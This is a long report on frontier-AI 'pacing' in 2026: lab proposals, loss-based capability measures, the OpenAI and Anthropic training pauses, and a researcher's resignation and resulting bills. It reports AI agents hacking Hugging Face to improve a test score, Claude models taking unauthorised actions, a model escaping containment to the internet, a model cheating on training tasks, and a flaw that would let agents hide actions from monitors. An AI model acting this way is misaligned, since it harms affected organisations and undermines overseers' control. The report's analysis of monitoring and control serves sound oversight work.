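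The White House later came closer to what lab staff had in mind. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work inside a lab with access much like an employee's.

### What Anthropic offered to do alone

Amodei's September essay had set out three steps. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

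He linked the goal of "pacing the frontier" to the July statement, but attributed his change of view to the faster progress since the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face. The name and some of the framework seem to have come from the statement. It is less clear that the statement persuaded him of anything, since he had signed it.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and some way of pacing frontier development. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which it will not use a new model for research on making future models more capable but can still release it or use it for other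 work.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this hopelessly inadequate. He compared it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of full self-improvement and the capabilities he fears, in which case six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days.

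Amodei's answer is mostly about competition. When he announced the wait, he also said that Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. He called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Competition explains why one lab might stop at 14 days, but it does not make 14 days enough, and the wait in Amodei's own proposed law is at least four times as long.

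### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet said how to measure the pace. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they would show competitors how its models compared with theirs.

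A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_N$, its loss and perplexity are

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the four correct tokens in a text. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is their average, 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.83. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.83 equally likely options. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

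OpenAI measures loss, which it also calls log-perplexity, on its own private code. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other figures follow from the formula if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The probability is a geometric average.

| Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
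|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, which it expects |

Small differences in loss can therefore matter a lot, and OpenAI's loss has started falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed nearly three years to go from 0.76 to 0.70. At the later rate it would need less than five months, so labs would have little time to negotiate a limit in that range.

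Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the measure into a policy proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

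The proposal contains no numbers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes what the proposal currently restricts. Pachocki used firmer language in an MIT Technology Review interview published on 7 December, saying that "we must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

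### Kaplan's objections to the measure

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and also published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first problem is that loss measures a model after pretraining, so it misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own index of capability, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower score (137 compared with 149). A limit set at 0.88 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

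Labs could also change the number by altering how they train a model or format the test, without changing how dangerous the model is. Finally, Kaplan objects that a cap on pretraining would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face break-in somewhat supports this concern, because OpenAI's agents attacked the company while trying to get a better score on a test.

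Comparing labs is also difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not how high they are. An auditor could test every lab's models on a secret set of texts, but no such test is known to exist. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also shows mathematically that perplexity is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because it rewards confidence as well. On ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time gets all ten right, with a loss of 0.67. A model that gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.10.

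Still, loss reflects improvements in pretraining techniques, which gives it an advantage over computing power, the measure that the 2023 organisers suggested and California's SB 53 uses. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer, one of its co-founders revealed in a post reported by 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Better techniques had let the company reach the frontier below the usual legal threshold, and a count of operations does not reflect them. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred loss for this reason, though he was unsure it was exactly the right measure for pacing.

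Kaplan wanted to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to game than any single measure, but also harder to agree on, because the labs would have to decide how much weight each measure gets. Kaplan also offered to share data with OpenAI and others, and supported placing outside evaluators inside the labs.

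His figures also show that Anthropic kept making progress despite the talk about pacing. The curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is considerably more capable than the company's best public one.

### Which of the tools now exist

The July letter did not list the tools its signatories wanted, so any list has to be based on what pacing would require in practice. Most of the tools that existed by early December came from the companies, much as Schulman had hoped.

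| Tool | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A measure of the pace | OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves, but on different scales and without an agreed common measure |
| A limit | None agreed, and no figure proposed |
| Outside checks | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, by the company's own choice |
| A brake on automated AI research | Anthropic's 14-day wait, as an experiment |
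| A way for labs to coordinate legally | None known |
| An international channel | A US-China agreement to communicate about incidents, and a planned dialogue |

The companies can improve the measures and admit evaluators without waiting for the US government. Amodei says some forms of coordination between them will need government support. Permission to coordinate and a treaty with China were the parts of the July request that most needed the US government, and it had made little progress on either.

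## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Within five weeks of the publication of the July letter, which did not ask any company to slow down, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that they had stopped some of their training. OpenAI stopped again in September. No frontier lab had come closer to what the 2023 signatories wanted, so it matters whether protest influenced the decisions to stop.

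All three pauses were partial. In the summer, both companies mainly stopped reinforcement learning. This kind of training takes place in "environments", which are simulated workspaces that each contain a task and a way of scoring it.

| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | By 4 August at the latest | Late July or August; no date given | 20 September |
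| End | By 18 August, but the largest planned run and many Astra workloads stayed on hold | Mostly over by 31 August, after "several weeks" | 1 October |
| Trigger | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that the Astra model had critical hacking ability | Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests | A research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have |
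| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models; some hacking evaluations | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and running them with tools |
| What continued | Smaller-scale training and evaluations, other research, product work | Reinforcement learning in other environments | Work on less capable models |
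| Condition for resuming | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | A new real-time monitor; for some environments, a manual review | Validated fixes and further adversarial testing |

### When the pauses began

News reports disagree about when OpenAI's first pause began. AsiaOne dated it to July, while ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) treated it as starting on 18 August, the day of the announcement. Most of the confusion arises because OpenAI described two halts in its statement that day. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It separately described the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, giving no dates but using the past tense, so that pause must have begun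 by 4 August. 凤凰网's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, likewise dated its start to at least two weeks before the announcement.

ABC News therefore dated the start too late. AsiaOne's date fits the earlier halt. That halt probably also interrupted some reinforcement learning, which requires running the model.

On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability and stopped all Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), which suggests that the government had not ordered the delay.

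Sources also disagree about when the September incident happened. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates it to 2 September, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, dates it to 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training was suspended for 11 days before resuming on 1 October.

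### What the companies changed

OpenAI expanded its monitoring to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If it looks like a serious breach, staff are supposed to stop the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

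OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the company had no spare chips, it could run those models about a sixth less ($1 - 1/1.2 \approx 0.17$). Over a year, that would equal about two months of lost work, longer than either of OpenAI's announced pauses. The added computing power varies widely between tasks, and OpenAI keeps buying chips, so the real delay is probably smaller. Still, the permanent safeguards may slow development more than the pauses did.

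Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic installed the monitor in its own hacking evaluations and a modified version in its riskier training environments. It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt similar precautions.

OpenAI's new system only partly worked in the September incident. According to TechSpot, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI abandoned that model and planned a new training run with better alignment. It also barred internet access during frontier training and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments.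 BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed before it resumed training.

Both companies also turned to outside reviewers. Anthropic planned an independent review of its incidents with METR. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review at OpenAI. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Outsiders could now find faults in OpenAI's systems, which is a real change since 2023. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so the public still had only the company's word for them.

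### The case for the July letter

The best-known claim that the letter worked came from Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher. After the companies disclosed their summer pauses, Roon wrote on X, "Pacing the frontier success story?" *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Elsewhere, Nolan wrote more cautiously that the labs acted partly in response to staff concern.

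The post is weak evidence because it ends in a question mark. Roon went on to say that next time the labs should act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events", which implies that the incidents were the reason for the pauses.

Other arguments for the letter's influence are stronger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both signed it, and both could influence a decision to stop training. OpenAI also called its August announcement "Pacing model development". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, noted the similarity to the letter's wording and quoted Pachocki telling reporters that it was important to build tools for "coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". This is close to what the signatories had requested.

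But executives who sign a letter and then pause training may be acting on the same opinion both times. According to Nolan, the incidents also prompted the letter. If so, the letter and the pauses had a common cause.

### The case for the incidents

The order of events makes the incidents a more likely cause of the pauses than the letter. OpenAI stopped running frontier models with tools immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, which it disclosed a week before the letter appeared on 28 July, so the letter cannot have caused that decision. The letter could have influenced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, but only if OpenAI decided on it between 28 July and 4 August.

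Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to investigate its own models in July. It reported three incidents on 30 July, two days after the letter came out, so the investigation almost certainly began before the letter. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident involving Claude on 4 August. Anthropic presented its pauses as a response to these events.

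Anthropic did mention the letter, but put it in a different category from its own pauses. It treated the pauses as pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and the letter as a matter of pacing across the field, which requires government and industry to coordinate.

Anthropic had also slowed some of its work for safety reasons before anyone wrote the letter. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was cheating on its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. These measures fell short of a general halt, but they show that Anthropic could interrupt its own work without a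 public campaign. In August it described them as pacing, a word the letter had made popular.

OpenAI gave more than one reason for its pause. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had made the work more urgent. Sam Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as thezvi recounts. Forlini also reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's own announcement did not put it that strongly. If Forlini is right, Astra's hacking ability might have been enough to stop some of the work even without the break-in.

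None of these reasons involves the letter. OpenAI had publicly endorsed it, so the company had little reason to hide any influence its staff had on the decision, as a company otherwise might.

Anthropic's behaviour in mid-August is also hard to explain if the company was trying to satisfy the signatories. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic believed its safety guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Yet some of Anthropic's own training had probably already stopped by then, since the company said on 31 August that its pause had lasted several weeks. If Anthropic had paused because of the letter, it would have had good reason to say so when OpenAI announced its pause.

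The September pause is the clearest test of whether public pressure or a new incident led OpenAI to stop training, because the two came at different times. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting around 11 September, Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival labs. Resignations, warnings from former researchers and further disclosures about agents had prompted the discussion, but OpenAI kept training until 20 September, when it stopped because a model had got onto the internet. It resumed after fixing the flaws.

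刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, relayed suspicions that the August pause was marketing, or that labs might start blaming safety when a training run had gone badly. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but OpenAI had a strong reason to keep going because its investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. A shortage of computing power does not explain the August pause, because the shortage Siddiqui described came from heavy use of Astra after its release in September.

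### The labs that did not announce a pause

Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta also signed the letter, and Meta had disclosed autonomous hacks by its own AI that summer, but neither company has announced a pause. Employee signatures and an incident were therefore not enough to produce one.

The closest comparison is between Meta and Anthropic. ABC News reported that OpenAI's July break-in was the only recent case in which a model had escaped from a closed test. In the others, including those at Meta and Anthropic, someone had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. Both Meta and Anthropic had signatories and broadly similar incidents, but only Anthropic is known to have paused, so something else must explain the difference.

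Management may have mattered more than staff. The two companies that announced pauses were also the two that had officially endorsed the letter. This is the best evidence that the letter had some influence, since endorsing it could make it embarrassing to carry on as before. But the same pattern would be expected if the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were already more worried than those of Google DeepMind and Meta. The comparison may also miss some pauses, because a company can pause without telling anyone. Anthropic disclosed its own pause only after most of the work had resumed.

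On balance, the incidents were the main cause of all three pauses, though Astra's hacking ability also contributed to OpenAI's first. The September pause would almost certainly have happened without the letter, and Anthropic's very probably would have too. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have paused for two weeks in the summer without the letter, because the company never said when it made that decision. The letter probably influenced how the companies described the pauses, and it may have made them more willing to announce them.

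### Compared with what the 2023 signatories wanted

The pauses were much shorter than the six months requested in 2023. OpenAI's two announced halts totalled 25 days, about a seventh of that, though its largest planned run was on hold for longer. The halts may still have been disruptive. Shortly after the August announcement, OpenAI's head of alignment, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal" (quoted by Forkast).

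The pauses were also narrower than the one demanded in 2023, which was mainly about pretraining. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported stopping any pretraining in the summer of 2026. The online commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judged Anthropic's pause smaller than OpenAI's and noted that Anthropic had just released a new model, Fable 5.1, whose training had probably finished some time before.

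The pause delayed OpenAI's next product little, if at all. Altman said in August that he still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘. Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it was the product of OpenAI's largest training run to date. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record high in August. That figure counts experiments of any size, so it is compatible with a halt to the biggest runs, but it suggests that research at OpenAI had not stopped. OpenAI's policy newsletter *Pacing our model development* explained that "the point is not to stop progress".

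Verification was the weakest part of the pauses. The 2023 signatories had asked for a pause that outsiders could check as it happened. Anthropic announced its summer pause after most of the affected work had restarted. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only when the two weeks were over, although its largest planned run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. In September OpenAI waited five days to announce that it had stopped and 22 days to announce that it had resumed. METR and Redwood examined incidents and safeguards, but no outside body is known to have confirmed which training runs stopped, or for how long.

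The pauses also fell short in coverage because OpenAI and Anthropic each acted alone in 2026, rather than all the key companies stopping together. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the field agreed on shared safety standards.

In one respect the 2026 pauses were better designed than the one proposed in 2023, because OpenAI and Anthropic named specific safeguards that had to be in place before training could restart. But the companies decided for themselves when those safeguards were in place. In September OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident" in the additional safeguards.

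Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who has since co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down". All three pauses were ad hoc. In each case the company stopped only after its models had done something it had not authorised, and competitors could not know in advance what would make it stop. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again but has not said what would make it do so.

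A joint arrangement would come closer to what Adler wants, but it carries an antitrust risk that Alaga and Schuett pointed out in 2023. By late September, according to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

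## Calls for a legal halt and Jacob Coxon's resignation

A law that stopped every lab at once would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not colluding. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its "Statement on Superintelligence". The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and keep control of it.

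They did not say who would judge the consensus, or how much public support would be enough. It was also unclear which training runs the ban would cover. A lab plans a run's total computation in advance, which is why the 2023 organisers suggested using it as a threshold. But a lab learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. Under a ban on superintelligence, a lab could have kept training bigger models for years, arguing each time that the next one would not be superintelligent.

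Besides Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the signatories included former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, although all three had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which did not commit them to any action.

The institute published with the statement a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or at all. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The second condition was clearly far from being met. However, the institute had an interest in the result, and few people will tell a pollster that they want something before it is proven safe.

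No frontier lab stopped development, and no legislature banned superintelligence. OpenAI completed its restructuring six days after the statement, and four months later Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he had led its Safeguards Research Team since early 2025 and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He warned in his letter that the world was "in peril", and Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". He did not identify a practice that Anthropic should end, so we cannot check whether the company ended it. Fifteen days after he left, Anthropic dropped its pause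 pledge, a change it was probably already preparing before his departure.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, had a more specific complaint about advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that she had resigned on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements, according to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*. The test went ahead, and OpenAI is not known to have changed its plans because of her.

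### What Jacob Coxon said

Jacob Coxon was less senior than Sharma. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in a seven-post thread on X. He was leaving the industry, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself, but he criticised their staff for different reasons. Nolan quotes him as saying that people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to build superintelligence first because no competitor would act responsibly, which is the company's main justification for building frontier models.

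Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. He thought the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post that goes through the thread (paddo, 2026). He asked other lab researchers to demand different conditions before they started training a superintelligent system.

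OpenAI unintentionally gave Coxon some support. Nolan reports that on the day Coxon resigned, the company told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, only ten days after announcing its summer pause.

### The colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic's original pause pledge in 2023 and now led its alignment science team, replied the same evening that "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning getting it to act as its developers intend, and was "not clearly on track" to get one, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

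Samuel Marks, who led another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said developers carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

They confirmed most of what Coxon had said about beliefs inside the labs, and Marks also confirmed Coxon's explanation of the race. But Hubinger did not agree that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. He wrote that the company was "trying its best", and he considered the risk from current models low. His estimate also covered ten years, whereas Coxon's "end of the decade" was less than four and a half years away.

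### Why this warning spread

On 13 September paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post, far more than the earlier resignations had drawn. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter about 1 million in its first two days. One person can account for several views on X, so a report that Coxon's posts had reached "more than 100 million people" overnight was probably too high.

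paddo attributes it to the colleagues' replies, which turned one person's claim into something closer to a disclosure by Anthropic's staff. Neither Leike nor Sharma is known to have had such immediate public support from senior people who were staying. This seems the best explanation for why journalists and politicians took the thread so seriously. It explains the first night less well, because the replies and the surge in views came within hours of each other.

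Lichtenberg emphasises the backlash against data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. Three polling and research groups found that American opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres rapidly was good, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Hinton resigned before this backlash began, so his warning could not draw on existing public anger.

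The backlash probably made people more willing to listen, but Sharma resigned in one of the months when opinion turned, and his letter got less than a hundredth of Coxon's audience. People can also oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without thinking about extinction.

A more important change since February was that AI agents had broken into real companies. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, cites the attack on Hugging Face as a tangible example of AI going rogue. Coxon could refer to an incident from July, whereas earlier researchers had asked the public to imagine an AI system escaping human control.

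Publicity and luck also helped the thread spread. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Lichtenberg also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

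### The case against him

Forlini thought the thread was vague and lacked proof. Coxon did not publish emails, describe a decision in which managers had ignored a danger, or name a project that should end. The journalist Ian Krietzberg similarly said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he had revealed no private information about its practices. Forlini also complained that Coxon did not say what to do. That complaint is less fair, since Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, but he did not explain who should impose it or what would end it.

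In an interview the next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He worried that pressure to race would lead people to "cut corners" in the future. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that taking part in the race was itself irresponsible. His other remarks suggest that he did. He considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Internal documents would do little to settle this argument because it is about policy.

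Critics also questioned how much he knew. Coxon told Axios he had worked at Anthropic for four months, but paddo relays a report that he joined in July, which would mean he was there for ten weeks at most. He worked on pretraining, not safety. His short stay weakens his account of Anthropic's culture, which would have been easy to dismiss without Hubinger and Marks.

Some people regarded all such warnings as advertising by companies that wanted to look powerful before selling shares. Coxon had less reason than most to advertise for them, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested and gave up what could have been a large sum. However, he still owned equity in OpenAI.

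### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic first responded by telling CBS in a statement that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. But on 13 September, the day after publishing his essay on pacing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with ..."

In that essay, Amodei gave a warning almost as alarming as Coxon's. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

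The two men therefore disagreed mainly about the remedy. Coxon wanted people outside the companies to decide whether the last stage of development should begin, and was open to a ban on further improvement. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believed developers could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. It is unclear what would change his mind, since Anthropic's head of alignment science had said there was no plan yet for superintelligence.

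Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was the wrong person to set the speed of AI development because, even if his concern was genuine, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, amid talk of a potential $30 trillion market. Amodei was not asking the public to rely on Anthropic alone, since he wanted governments to impose some rules on every company, but Anthropic sets its own pace until governments act.

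### What followed in Congress and New York

| Proposal or measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Unveiled on 23 September; not passed |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune bill on testing and blocking dangerous models | Known from a single news report; not passed |
| New York City Council bills | Under consideration in October; none known to have passed |
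| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed by six companies; a pledge without the force of law |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Working since October |

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the closest that federal lawmakers have come to what the 2025 signatories wanted. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes two measures. The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is stricter than the ban the 2025 signatories wanted, which could have ended once their conditions were met.

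The second measure would pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who worked on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking in a personal capacity. They went much further than the signatories of the July letter. Forlini had hoped that Coxon's thread would make it easier for other researchers to speak. These endorsements came two weeks later, but neither man is known to have cited Coxon as his reason.

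Coxon probably did not cause the bill. Sanders was already drafting it when the thread appeared, according to paddo, and said the next day that he would introduce it soon. Coxon gave the bill a much larger audience, but Cappelletti thought it faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, and the White House had refused to slow AI development. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

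Support from both parties would matter more, but the evidence for it is thin. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the thread. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that he then sponsored a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block any model that created a catastrophic risk. A bill sponsored by the majority leader would have been major news in Washington, yet Cappelletti wrote 11 days later that lawmakers were struggling to agree even on rules much milder than Sanders's, so the report should be treated as unconfirmed. Cruz's remark shows only that the thread got his attention.

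The New York City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, four days after news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) also listed Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo among the expected witnesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied.

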